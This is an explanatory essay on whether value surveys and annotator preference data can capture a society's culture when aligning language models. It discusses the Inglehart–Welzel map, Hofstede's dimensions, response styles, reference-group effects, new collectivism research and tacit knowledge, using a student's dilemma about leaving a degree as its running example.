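# Can survey and preference data capture a society's culture when aligning AI systems?

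## What does it mean to align an AI system with a culture?

Cultural alignment is the attempt to make an AI system's responses fit the culture of a particular society or group, that is, the meanings, values, norms and practices that its members share and pass on. The systems are mostly large language models, which generate the text in assistants such as ChatGPT. People in many countries now ask these models about work, marriage and family, but a small number of companies in a few countries build the most widely used ones.

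Developers and researchers who want to fit a model to a society rely largely on survey data and preference data. Survey data are the answers that a sample of people give to fixed questions about their values, beliefs or conduct. Preference data are records of which of several model responses people, called annotators, judged better, or how they rated them. Critics, many of them drawing on anthropology, doubt that either kind of data can capture a culture.

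### The same request in two societies

A university student hates the degree their parents chose, is failing it, and wants to leave for a different career. The parents took out loans to pay for it and say the family will be humiliated if the student quits. An adviser in Milwaukee might reasonably start from the student's right to choose their own life. An adviser in Nanjing might start from the loans and the family's standing, and ask who could talk to the parents first. Both could be giving good advice for where they are.

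Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put this dilemma and nine others to three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), in some versions adding a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). For English prompts that named the country, the average over the ten dilemmas was 3.05 for India and 4.40 for Germany. The models seem to adjust their advice to the country already, although the scoring models also saw the country's name, which may have influenced their scores. It is much harder to tell whether 3.05 is the right score for India. Jeripity Venkata compared the replies with national survey averages, but several of those averages, once converted to the five-point scale, are exactly 1 or 5. That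 would require every respondent in the country to have given the same extreme answer, so the reported distances between the models and local values are weak evidence.

Evidence about people gives the two advisers some support. In *Situational self-assertion in self–other dilemmas among young adults in five cultures*, Hirai and Lamborn (2026) asked 1,239 university students in the United States, China, Korea, Taiwan and Japan what they would do if parents or friends objected to their choice of spouse, job, lunch or television programme. When parents objected, the American and Japanese students held to their own wishes most and the Chinese students least. But the averages across all situations were close, at 3.82 in the United States and 3.49 in China on a six-point scale. That gap was smaller than the standard deviation within either country (0.53 and 0.41, respectively).

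The importance of the issue affected students' answers far more than their culture did. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of effect size, importance scored 0.463 and culture 0.043. The figures are not strictly comparable, because each student answered at both levels of importance but belonged to only one culture. Still, students in all five places insisted more on marriage and careers than on lunch. A model trained on the rule that Chinese users defer to their parents would misjudge many Chinese students, probably including some who want to leave a degree course.

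### Where the data enter

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable. The finished model can continue almost any text plausibly, and it picks up the habits of the people who wrote its training text. Jeripity Venkata suggests that English-language self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts push advice towards individual choice.

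Developers then train the model on examples of requests with good replies, and after that many of them use preference data. An annotator sees two replies to the same request and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply that annotators preferred. They then adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores. Suppose one reply urges the unhappy student to tell the parents frankly, and another suggests speaking to an uncle first. If most annotators prefer the first, the language model will probably advise frankness more often to users everywhere, including in places where no annotator lives. Jeripity Venkata offers this as a second possible source of individualist advice, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

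A language model can also take the annotator's place. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a test of how models answer children aged 7 to 11. A judge model grades each reply against a written rubric and suggests improvements, and the researchers used this feedback to revise replies and train a new model on them. When the test names a country (China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan), the judge model also receives written cultural rules for that country. This procedure removes the annotator's intuition, but someone still has to decide what makes a good answer in Pakistan and write it down.

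Developers can use survey data as a training target. In the World Values Survey (2024), interviewers in many countries ask people how strongly they agree that making their parents proud has been a main goal in life. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which combines that survey with a European counterpart, also covers a child's duty to care for an ill parent. If, hypothetically, 60 per cent of a country's respondents agreed strongly with the item about parental pride, developers could train a model to pick "agree strongly" about 60 per cent of the time when asked to answer as someone from that country. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) describes most existing approaches as working in this one direction, taking predefined values from standardised surveys and other collections and building them into the system.

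Researchers also use the same surveys to test finished models, comparing a model's answers with those of real respondents. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that most research evaluating cultural alignment uses this method, and questions whether it is adequate. One common version names a country and asks the model whether people there believe that claiming government benefits without entitlement is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. The model then has to report what other people think, whereas a survey respondent gives a personal opinion. A model could answer every such question correctly and still give the unhappy student the same advice in Nanjing as in Milwaukee.

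### What culture is, and what researchers measure instead

Social scientists have never agreed on a definition of culture. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) collects several definitions, and which one is used affects which data would be relevant. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede described culture as a "collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another. If culture is in people's minds, then surveying a sample of people and averaging their answers is a natural way to measure it. Hofstede's questionnaires produced national scores on dimensions such as individualism and collectivism.

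Other scholars look for culture in shared meanings. They care what leaving a degree means to the family, who might see it as ingratitude, a broken promise, or simply a change of plan. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took this view. He used the term "thick description" for an account of behaviour that includes the context and meanings through which the people involved understand it.

On a third account, culture consists of practices, the things people do together in particular settings. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) argues that values emerge through social practice rather than already existing inside people, ready to be extracted. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of how models assist users in East and Southeast Asia, comes close to this account. Its topics include how to disagree without anyone losing face, which involves indirect wording, careful timing and the right intermediary,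 none of which a national score for individualism records.

Research on language models has mostly ignored these disagreements. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used proxies, measurable things that stand in for culture. Some proxies were demographic: 37 papers used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. Others concerned a domain of life, such as food or etiquette. Of the 55 papers that used this kind of proxy, 25 studied emotions and values. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this focus partly to convenience, because surveys such as the World Values Survey supply ready-made questions. They also note that researchers choose demographic categories that follow Western debates about diversity, so caste,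 for instance, rarely appears.

They accept proxies because nobody can study "culture" directly with a computer program, and a paper about table manners in Indonesia still measures something real. They object when a researcher measures table manners, or answers to a question about government benefits, and reports a result about Indonesian culture.

Two years later the habit persisted. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 tests of language technology and sorted them by how they frame culture:

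- **Knowledge:** facts and traditions, such as holidays and dishes.
- **Preference:** shared moral, social or political attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys or from pooled annotations.
- **Dynamics:** what people do and mean in a particular interaction.
- **Bias:** stereotypes and the harm they cause to groups.

Most of the prominent tests fell under knowledge or preference. Survey and preference data both belong to the preference framing. AlKhamissi and colleagues trace this framing to cross-cultural psychology and say it remains attractive because it makes large comparisons possible. They also mark recurring faults in a table of the tests (it has 21 rows, though the text gives the number as 20). They mark 16 tests for treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture and six for equating cultures with nation states. They chose the tests by hand and do not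 claim a representative sample, so these counts show that the faults occur in well-known tests but not how common they are in the field.

### Three claims inside one objection

Many critics think that collecting more data of the same kind would not help. They usually object that culture is too deep and complex for such data to capture, which is hard to test as stated. The objection combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

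One claim about culture is that it is partly unconscious. Orlowski and colleagues hold that people struggle to articulate the nuances of their own culture and rely on intuition. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can act on or recognise but cannot fully put into words. For example, a Korean student may choose the right honorific for a parent but be unable to state the rule. Studies would support the claim if they found a regular pattern in people's behaviour that their own answers omit or contradict, and would count against it if well-made questions, such as questions about concrete cases, revealed the pattern. The claim is a bigger problem for surveys than for preference data, because an annotator who cannot say why a reply sounds rude can still mark it as the worse of two.

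Critics also say that the parts of a culture have meaning only together. Orlowski and colleagues call culture interconnected and contingent, and therefore hard to reduce to simple abstractions. Obeying one's parents may mean something different where parents have spent the family's savings on a degree and expect support in old age than where the state pays for education and pensions. If the critics are right, people who give the same survey answer in different societies should behave differently or differ in their other beliefs. The objection would be much weaker if researchers could infer the connections between a culture's parts from the answers themselves.

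Hirai and Lamborn found almost identical overall averages for self-assertion in Korea and Japan, at 3.73 and 3.72. Yet the Korean students asserted themselves much more towards friends than towards parents, while the Japanese students showed no overall difference between the two. A single score would have hidden this contrast, but it showed up in a questionnaire that varied the situation and the other person. So isolated answers can mislead, as the critics say, but a set of answers may still show how the parts of a culture are related.

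Another view is that culture belongs to groups. Schmer-Galunder objects that AI datasets treat a community as merely a collection of separate people. A norm that children consult their parents before marrying exists partly because people expect it of one another and disapprove when somebody ignores it, and a set of private opinions may not include those expectations. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) makes a related argument against tests that group survey answers by class, education, gender and age. It asserts, without measurements, that what a group acknowledges as its culture is mostly independent of its members' class or schooling.

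Better evidence for the group claim would be two groups with the same spread of private opinions but different norms, or a norm that survives although most members privately dislike it. But the claim would matter less in practice if researchers could infer a group's norms from individual answers, either from the pattern of agreement in those answers or by asking people what others expect.

### Describing a culture and conforming to it

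All three claims concern whether data describe a culture correctly. Whether an AI system should conform to that culture is a separate question, which survey data alone cannot settle. Schmer-Galunder distinguishes the two questions when listing the assumptions behind current practice: that developers can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that values are suitable targets for optimisation. Someone could accept that the numbers are accurate and still reject the last assumption.

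The child-safety test shows why the difference matters. Arif and colleagues let family roles, school norms and ways of seeking help vary by country but held core protections against harm and exploitation fixed. They also examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter of the replies sent the child to a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third explicitly named an adult outside the situation. That check was not specific to any country, but a model that followed an accurately measured norm of turning to one's parents would make the same mistake more often where that norm is strongest.

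An accurate national average may also fail to describe an individual user. If 80 per cent of a country's respondents thought that children should follow their parents' choice of career, the student asking for help could still belong to the other 20 per cent. Jeripity Venkata concedes that the experiment measured how models behave, not what users in each country want from them. Some users may want the advice a neighbour would give, while others may turn to a machine because they have already heard that advice.

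A model may also need information about a culture to help someone depart from it. If the student decides to leave the course, useful advice in Nanjing would cover who should speak to the parents, when, and how to acknowledge the loans. Such advice requires detailed knowledge of how families there handle disagreement, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether the student should obey.

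## What do value surveys measure, and can societies be compared by them?

A developer who wants to know what families in a country expect of their children will probably turn first to the World Values Survey. Since 1981, research teams have interviewed adults in participating countries in repeated waves. They usually interview at least 1,000 people in each country, mostly face to face, and try to make the sample representative of the adult population. The sixth wave ran from 2010 to 2014, according to the organisers' notice *WVS Cultural map time-series* (2015), and the seventh from 2017 to 2022.

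*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses the seventh wave, in which interviewers worked in local languages. It separates ordinal questions, whose answers have an order (such as how often a person attends religious services), from categorical questions, whose answers don't (such as which of several goals a country should put first). Most of the survey questions are about what people value or believe, and a smaller share are about what they have done. All the data are what people were willing to tell an interviewer in answer to questions someone else wrote.

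### From interviews to a map

The survey's best-known product is the cultural map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which plots each country on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, up to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and taking part in politics.

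Ten survey items determine a country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. Eight are single questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are small indices. The post-materialist index measures whether people put aims such as free speech ahead of order and stable prices. The autonomy index measures whether they would rather children learned independence and determination than obedience and religious faith.

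Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt a version of the map in order to place language models on it. They used the 88 countries that had complete data and worked in four steps:

1. They averaged the answers to each item within each country, which left ten numbers per country.
2. They standardised each item, because some scales run from 1 to 10 and others from 1 to 3. This means subtracting the average of all the countries and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries spread. If the countries averaged 4 on abortion with a standard deviation of 1.5, a country at 7 would get (7 − 4) / 1.5 = 2.
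3. They ran a principal component analysis, which replaces the ten numbers with a few weighted sums. The software chooses weights for the first sum that make the countries differ on it as much as possible. It then finds a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much as it can of the remaining differences.
4. They stretched and shifted the two sums to match the published map, with x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. This changes the units but not the order of the countries.

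Two numbers can replace ten because countries' answers to the items are correlated. Countries where many people accept abortion also tend to be countries where many accept homosexuality, so one sum can keep most of the information in both. A summary of the survey hosted by KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reports that the two dimensions account for more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries on the ten items. That percentage applies only to country averages, because the first step removed the differences between people in the same country.

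The positions are also fairly predictable. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) argued that a few variables in a model of modernisation largely shape a society's values, and they published predicted positions for countries before the interviews began. They expected errors, since each country also has its own history and leaders. Predictability is good evidence that the map isn't noise, but weaker evidence that the questions mean the same thing everywhere, because the variables that predict values could also predict how people use a rating scale.

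The map is coarse in other ways. *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* draws on data from 2005 to 2020, so two neighbouring points may come from interviews more than a decade apart. None of the ten survey items covers what grown children owe their parents. The closest is the preference for obedience in the autonomy index, which is little help to someone writing advice for a student in Nanjing.

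Hofstede's dimensions, the main alternative, come from a much narrower group. His 1980 study used questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries and reduced the answers to four factors: individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) examines how he built the individualism score, which rests mainly on six questions about what people want from a job. Wanting time for personal or family life counted towards individualism, while wanting training, or good lighting and ventilation, counted against it. Heine and colleagues reasonably question why wanting good ventilation should count as collectivist.

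Yet the resulting order of countries looks roughly right. Heine and colleagues cite work showing that it correlates with whether a country's main language lets speakers drop pronouns, and with whether people's satisfaction with life depends more on their feelings or on meeting social norms. They conclude that the order may be valid even if the method is not. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that The Culture Factor, the consultancy associated with Hofstede's framework, issued new individualism scores in 2023 because of concerns that the data were old and unrepresentative and that the questions might not measure individualism at all. Tests of AI systems that still use the 1980 figures therefore rely on scores that the consultancy has replaced.

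### Habits of answering

To compare countries' averages, researchers have to assume that a 5 means the same thing in each country. Response styles, which are habits of choosing certain answer options regardless of the question, violate that assumption.

*How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Talhelm, Wei, English and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence that people in some cultures agree with more survey statements than others do, even when the statements contradict each other. Suppose respondents in one country add a point to every answer. They will seem keener than others both on children following their parents' wishes and on children following their own. Researchers can cancel the extra point by subtracting one answer from the other, but if the questionnaire includes only the first statement, they will mistake the extra point for deference to parents.

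Other people avoid the ends of the scale. If one country's true average is 6 out of 7 and another's is 5, but people in the first move their answers halfway towards the midpoint of 4, both countries' averages will be 5. Researchers often standardise each person's answers, for instance by measuring each answer against that person's own average. This removes the effect of the habit, but it also removes a real difference if somebody does hold most of the listed values strongly. Heine and colleagues thought in 2002 that standardising, careful translation and similar measures could correct many of these problems.

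The map is less exposed to response habits than many psychological questionnaires. The trust question offers a choice between two statements, the petition question asks about behavior, and the post-materialist index makes people choose among goals, so a tendency to agree has little effect on the answers. The 10-point questions about God, abortion and homosexuality are more exposed to a habit of choosing extreme or moderate numbers.

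### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

Heine and colleagues were more worried about a problem these corrections do not fix. People judge themselves against those around them, usually without noticing. They called the resulting distortion the reference-group effect.

Suppose researchers could observe how much people put their families first in practice and score it from 0 to 10. One person scores 8 in a society where 8 is normal. When a survey asks whether they put their family first, they feel average and choose 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Another person scores 5 where the norm is 4. They feel a little more devoted than their neighbours and choose 5. Each person answers by comparing themselves with the local norm, so the less devoted person gives the higher answer. If the two samples consisted of people like these, the survey would rank the societies in the wrong order.

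Representative samples would produce a different error. If everyone compared themselves only with an accurate local average, the average answer would be 4 in both societies, and the survey would show no difference, however large the real gap in norms.

Heine and colleagues found that experts on East Asian and North American cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist, but standard measures of traits, attitudes and values didn't show this. The expected differences grew when the researchers manipulated which group people compared themselves with. They also found larger differences in collectivism between people of different cultural backgrounds living in one country than between people in different countries. One would normally expect the reverse, since people in the same country share schools, employers and television. But they may also judge themselves by a common standard, which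 would explain the result.

Later work supports the mechanism but does not show how strong it is in national surveys. In the experiments in *How are personality judgments made?*, people's ratings reflected how a person compared with others, whether they used a seven-point scale, a yes-or-no choice or a 990-point allocation task. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* compared several national measures of conscientiousness with behavioural and demographic indicators of it. The indicators correlated strongly with each nation's reputation for conscientiousness but not with how conscientious its people said they were.

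The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* provides direct evidence against the idea that people rate themselves only by comparison with their compatriots. It examined self-rated social status in the World Values Survey and another international survey. People in richer countries consistently placed themselves higher, whereas self-rated status should be unrelated to national wealth if people compared themselves only with compatriots. The preprint concludes that researchers can take differences on such scales at face value with more confidence.

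That conclusion seems too broad. The result shows that people don't always compare themselves only with compatriots. But people know roughly how rich their country is from news, prices and migration, and a label such as "upper class" gives them something fixed to judge by. It is much harder to know how dutiful families are elsewhere. The effect is probably strong for vague questions about one's own character and weak for questions that include a standard to judge by.

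An older study, Peng, Nisbett and Wong's *Validity Problems Comparing Values Across Cultures and Possible Solutions* (1997), points the same way. It compared conventional ratings and rankings of values with behavioural scenarios, which describe a concrete situation and ask what the respondent would do, and checked both against the judgments of experts on China and the United States. The scenarios matched the experts' judgments much better than the ratings and rankings did. Heine and colleagues report that the value measures explained virtually none of the variation in the experts' predictions.

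A habit of agreeing cannot explain why rankings failed, because nobody can rank every value first. Peng and colleagues suggested that people compare themselves with different groups and that they value what they lack. Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value choosing their own goals, and Americans were more likely than Chinese to value humility. Scenarios avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same situation. Hirai and Lamborn, for example, used a questionnaire that varied what a student chose and who objected to the choice.

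### Do the questions work the same way everywhere?

People who use a response scale the same way and don't judge themselves against their neighbours may still answer differently for reasons unrelated to the value being measured. For example, two people may be equally keen to influence politics, but one lives where charities often collect signatures in the street, while the other lives where the police might read the list of names. The second person signs fewer petitions, which counts as weaker self-expression on the cultural map.

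Measurement invariance means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Researchers usually test it with a model in which each answer equals a baseline for that question, plus a weight multiplied by the person's underlying value, plus error. They fit the model in each country and check whether the weights and baselines differ. If the weights are equal, a given rise in the value moves the answers by the same amount everywhere. If the baselines are equal as well, people with the same value give the same average answer in every country, and researchers can compare national averages. The petition question would fail this second condition because its baseline would differ between countries.

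Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the survey's main value dimensions in this way. They concluded that the measures are comparable only among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies, which would rule out most of the comparisons people make with the map.

Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart (2021) replied to this criticism in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*. They argue that a failed test often reflects arithmetic rather than a difference in understanding. If 97 per cent of a country's respondents give abortion the lowest possible rating, their answers hardly vary and so cannot correlate much with anything. The weight for that question will then differ from its weight in a divided country, even though everyone understood the question. They also found that measures which fail the tests still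 relate to other national characteristics as theory predicts.

The arithmetic is right, so a failed test cannot establish that respondents misunderstood the questions. It cannot establish that they understood them either, since misunderstanding would produce the same failure. The correlations with other national characteristics are less reassuring than they look, because measurement error could strengthen them. People in poorer and less democratic countries are likely to be more afraid of signing a petition, and the error this fear introduces would strengthen the expected correlation between self-expression and democracy.

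Alemán and Woods show that equal distances on the map need not represent equal differences in one underlying attitude. A large gap, such as that between Sweden and Pakistan, would probably remain after any reasonable correction, but a small gap between neighbours might not. Developers who train a model on single survey questions avoid the dispute about whether the items combine in the same way, but they still face the problem with the petition.

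### Thirty years of odd results on collectivism

These doubts have mattered most for collectivism, because researchers thought they already knew the answer. When psychologists began giving questionnaires on it in the 1990s, specialists on East Asia expected people there to score higher than Westerners. Talhelm and colleagues describe a review that pooled every study the reviewers could find in which East Asians and North Americans took surveys of individualism or collectivism. Across 76 studies, the review found no reliable difference in collectivism. Dolan (2026), in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*, compares the scales' success in detecting the expected difference to a coin flip, and mentions another review that found Japan less collectivist than the United States.

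Talhelm and colleagues accept that there is evidence for response styles and the reference-group effect, but they think the main fault lay in the concept. In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they argue that the old scales mixed two things. One is general warmth, which they call "warm fuzzy" collectivism. It includes liking people, enjoying their company, disapproving of competition, and extending this goodwill to strangers. The other is "responsibilism", a sense of binding duty to particular people, above all close family and friends.

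People can have strong obligations to each other without trusting each other. *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, an earlier essay from the Association for Psychological Science, cites research in which people in Ghana were much more likely than Americans to believe that their friends were secretly plotting against them.

If Westerners score higher on warmth and East Asians on duty, a scale containing both will show little difference between them. The answers to individual statements fit this account. *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026) gives two examples from the study, both rated from 1 to 7. "Winning is everything" averaged 3.5 in China and 2.3 in the United States. A statement that relationships matter more than one's own accomplishments averaged 3.7 in China and 4.6 in the United States. Most of the cultural psychologists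 the researchers asked had guessed the opposite for both statements.

These wrong guesses also weaken part of the earlier case against surveys. Peng and colleagues and Heine and colleagues both treated a mismatch with expert opinion as a sign that the survey had failed. But if experts can misjudge which country will agree with a plain statement, some of those mismatches may have been the experts' mistakes, so behaviour is a better check on surveys than expert opinion.

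The questions in the new scale are about concrete duties, such as whether families should care for ageing parents at home. A press release distributed by ResponseSource, *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, reports results from 12,247 people in 100 countries. Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia, with North America, Europe and Australia lowest. The scores overlapped little with those from eight of the most-cited older scales. They were also better than the older scales at predicting several outside measures, including how many people live alone and whether people give blood for relatives or for strangers.

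These checks vary in strength. Whether people think one should lie for a friend in court is another stated opinion. Living alone depends on income and housing as well as duty, and it is close in content to a question about keeping parents at home. A tendency to agree with statements could also raise scores on duty, perhaps most in the regions that scored highest. The pattern in blood donation is harder to explain in these ways, because giving blood involves no rating scale and the questionnaire is about family duty, not medicine.

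Dolan reports that the researchers blame the definition of collectivism, not the survey method. Their data support this, because they asked people to rate statements, as the old studies had, and found large differences. If comparison with neighbours erased every national difference, the new scale should also have failed to find any. This doesn't refute Heine and colleagues, though. "Care for ageing parents at home" describes a recognisable arrangement, much as a scenario does, so respondents have less need to ask whether they are more dutiful than their neighbours.

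Better questions can therefore repair a survey. But researchers needed evidence from behaviour, history and anthropology to discover that a scale labelled "collectivism" was partly measuring friendliness. They already had answers from seventy-six studies, and more answers to the same questions could not have revealed the fault.

The expected difference in individualism between Japan and the United States is disputed. *Individualism–Collectivism* builds an index for 102 countries from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and defines individualism by freedom, tolerance of differences and equality. Japan and the United States are only 2.2 points apart on its 100-point scale, according to the University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*. Vivian Vignoles, one of the researchers, says that Japanese psychologists have called the view of their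 society as collectivist a stereotype since the late 1990s.

Both indices can be right, because a society can value personal freedom about as much as Americans do and still expect more of sons and daughters. But a developer would build different models from them. A model tuned to the small gap in individualism might give a student in Osaka the same advice about leaving a degree as a student in Milwaukee, while one tuned to family duty would bring up the parents sooner. To choose between them, the developer needs to know what people in Osaka think a student owes parents who have borrowed for the degree, and could ask them directly.

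## Can people's answers reveal culture they are not aware of?

People answering a survey can only report what they know about themselves. The anthropologist and linguist Edward Sapir argued in *The Unconscious Patterning of Behavior in Society* (1927) that much of social life falls outside that knowledge. He often reasoned from grammar. English speakers follow rules of word order that most of them could not state, yet they notice at once when somebody breaks one. Sapir thought gestures worked in much the same way, with people responding to them by a code "written nowhere, known by none, and understood by all". He meant that individuals follow patterns they have never noticed, not that a society has an unconscious mind of its own.

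The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attributed such patterns to habitus, his word for the lasting dispositions that people acquire by growing up in particular circumstances. A boy from a house where nobody interrupts his father may still fall silent as an adult when an older man speaks, without deciding to or thinking of it as respect. If an interviewer asked whether older people deserve special respect, he could honestly say no. Bourdieu also distrusted the explanations people give to outsiders, because someone who has to explain a habit tends to offer a neat rule that doesn't match what people do.

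The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, which go unsaid for different reasons. People could put the first kind into words but have never had a reason to, so a good question may be enough to elicit it. The second is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. The third is collective knowledge, which Collins thought was the hardest to write down. For example, a cyclist in traffic has to know how drivers in that city treat cyclists, and learns this by riding among them.

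People who are unaware of their culture can therefore give incomplete or wrong answers about it. They may be unable to describe a norm they follow, like a Korean student who chooses the right honorific but can't explain the choice. They may misreport what they would do, like a father who tells an interviewer that his daughter may marry anyone she likes, and later refuses to meet her fiancé. Or they may have nothing to report because they have never thought of an alternative, like a family in which nobody has ever imagined a child choosing a degree alone.

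### Saying one thing and doing another

Researchers have the most evidence about misreporting, because they can compare what people say with what they do. In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the United States with a young Chinese couple. They made 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one business refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) uses the study to introduce the "attitudinal fallacy", the mistake of inferring how people behave in a situation from what they say about it.

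The comparison is imperfect because the owners answered a question about Chinese guests in general, while the person at the desk faced a particular couple accompanied by a white American. The answers might have predicted fairly well how the businesses treated Chinese travellers who arrived without a white companion. But they would have been wrong about this couple at nearly every stop.

LaPiere's businesses behaved better than they said they would, but employers in a later study by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian behaved worse. Jerolmack and Khan report that, based on the employers' answers after hearing a description of a hypothetical black applicant with a criminal record, 61.7 per cent would have been expected to call him back. When men matching the description applied, 14.7 per cent did. This is a problem for survey designers because the description was a concrete scenario,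 the kind of question that did better than ratings in Peng, Nisbett and Wong's comparison of China and the United States. Researchers also can't apply one standard correction for misreporting, because the error can go in either direction.

Misreporting can vary between societies. Jerolmack and Khan cite research in which Americans overstated their church attendance by about a factor of two, whereas Europeans showed no such bias. Suppose 40 per cent of Americans and 20 per cent of people in a European country told interviewers that they went every week. If only half of those Americans actually did, the two countries would have the same attendance, and the difference in the survey results would be due entirely to misreporting.

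But it would have found a real difference of another kind, since Americans evidently care more about appearing to be churchgoers. In a small Kansas community that a sociologist studied in the 1950s, residents publicly condemned alcohol and voted to keep the town dry, while many of them drank moderately at home. Their answers were a better guide to what people could say in public than to what they drank, which they reflected poorly. Someone who moved there and asked a chatbot for advice about inviting the neighbours to dinner would need to know both.

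What people say sometimes matches what they do closely. Correlations between what people say and how they vote have reached 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But for other behaviour, the reviews that Jerolmack and Khan cite often found no relationship, and they found no simple rule for predicting when words and conduct would match. A question about whom someone will vote for is about a choice they will make alone, on a known date, from a printed list. None of those conditions hold when a student tells their parents they are leaving a degree, and what the student eventually says may depend on who else is in the room.

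### What everybody shares

When everyone in a society does the same thing, people may not notice it or think of it as a choice. Bourdieu wrote that what is essential "goes without saying because it comes without saying". Interviewers can't easily discover such practices by asking, because respondents may never have met anyone who lives differently, and the question writers may not have noticed the practices either.

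Psychologists have tried to avoid the problem with implicit measures, tasks that reveal a tendency without asking people to describe it. *A Cultural Task Analysis of Implicit Independence* (Kitayama, Park and colleagues, 2009) used five such measures with students in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. In one task, participants drew their social network as a set of circles, and the researchers compared the circle each person drew for themselves with those for their friends. In another, participants were shown a line inside a square and redrew it in a square of a different size. People who attend only to the object find it easier to reproduce the line's exact length, while people who attend to the surroundings find it easier to keep the line in proportion to the square.

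The Japanese students scored as less independent than all three Western groups on all five measures. The Americans also scored as more independent than the British and the Germans on four of the measures. This pattern did not appear when the same students described their own independence in a conventional questionnaire.

The tasks separated societies that the self-reports did not. That doesn't prove the students were unable to report the difference, because the questionnaire may have been bad. Talhelm and colleagues did find large differences when they asked about concrete family duties, so people could say what they owed their relatives when asked. Researchers also have to interpret the implicit measures. For example, they have to decide that a large circle for oneself means independence, and not that the participant drew that circle first and had less room for the others. Some of the five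 measures also relied on participants' reports of their own emotions, so they did not avoid self-report entirely.

A developer would have trouble using such results in any case, because an average circle size doesn't show how a model should advise an unhappy student. AI researchers have mostly used "implicit" in a weaker sense, for a value that a speaker holds but doesn't state. In *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025) had one language model write conversations among four or five characters and remove lines that gave their values away. Other models then had to infer what the characters valued. When choosing from a list of 15 candidates, the best models scored about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.77 for three human participants.

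Liu and colleagues took the values from the World Values Survey and a collection of opinion-poll questions, and gave the characters attitudes to them at random. The test therefore measures whether a model can infer attitudes that people don't state, which is a useful skill for an assistant. It can't include a value that no survey writer noticed, and its characters don't represent any actual society.

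### Choosing instead of explaining

People who can't explain a judgment may still recognise the right answer when they see it. In *Motivation and justification* (2009), the sociologist Stephen Vaisey defended surveys on this basis. He distinguished practical thinking, which is quick and mostly unspoken, from the discursive thinking people use to justify themselves. Interviews draw on discursive thinking because they ask people to talk, whereas people can answer a fixed-choice question on instinct. Vaisey compared the interview to describing a suspect to a police artist and the survey question to picking the suspect out of a line-up.

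His evidence came from the National Study of Youth and Religion, which followed American teenagers over several years. In interviews, they gave vague and sometimes contradictory accounts of how they told right from wrong. The survey asked them to choose what they would do if they were unsure what was right: whatever would make them happy, whatever would help them get ahead, what a parent or teacher advised, or what God or scripture said. Their choices in 2002 predicted the morally relevant behaviour they reported in 2005 well. The teenagers seem to have had moral habits that they could recognise in a list even though they could not describe them.

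If this is right, unconscious culture is less of a problem for surveys than it first appears. Respondents only have to recognise an answer, as annotators do when they compare two replies.

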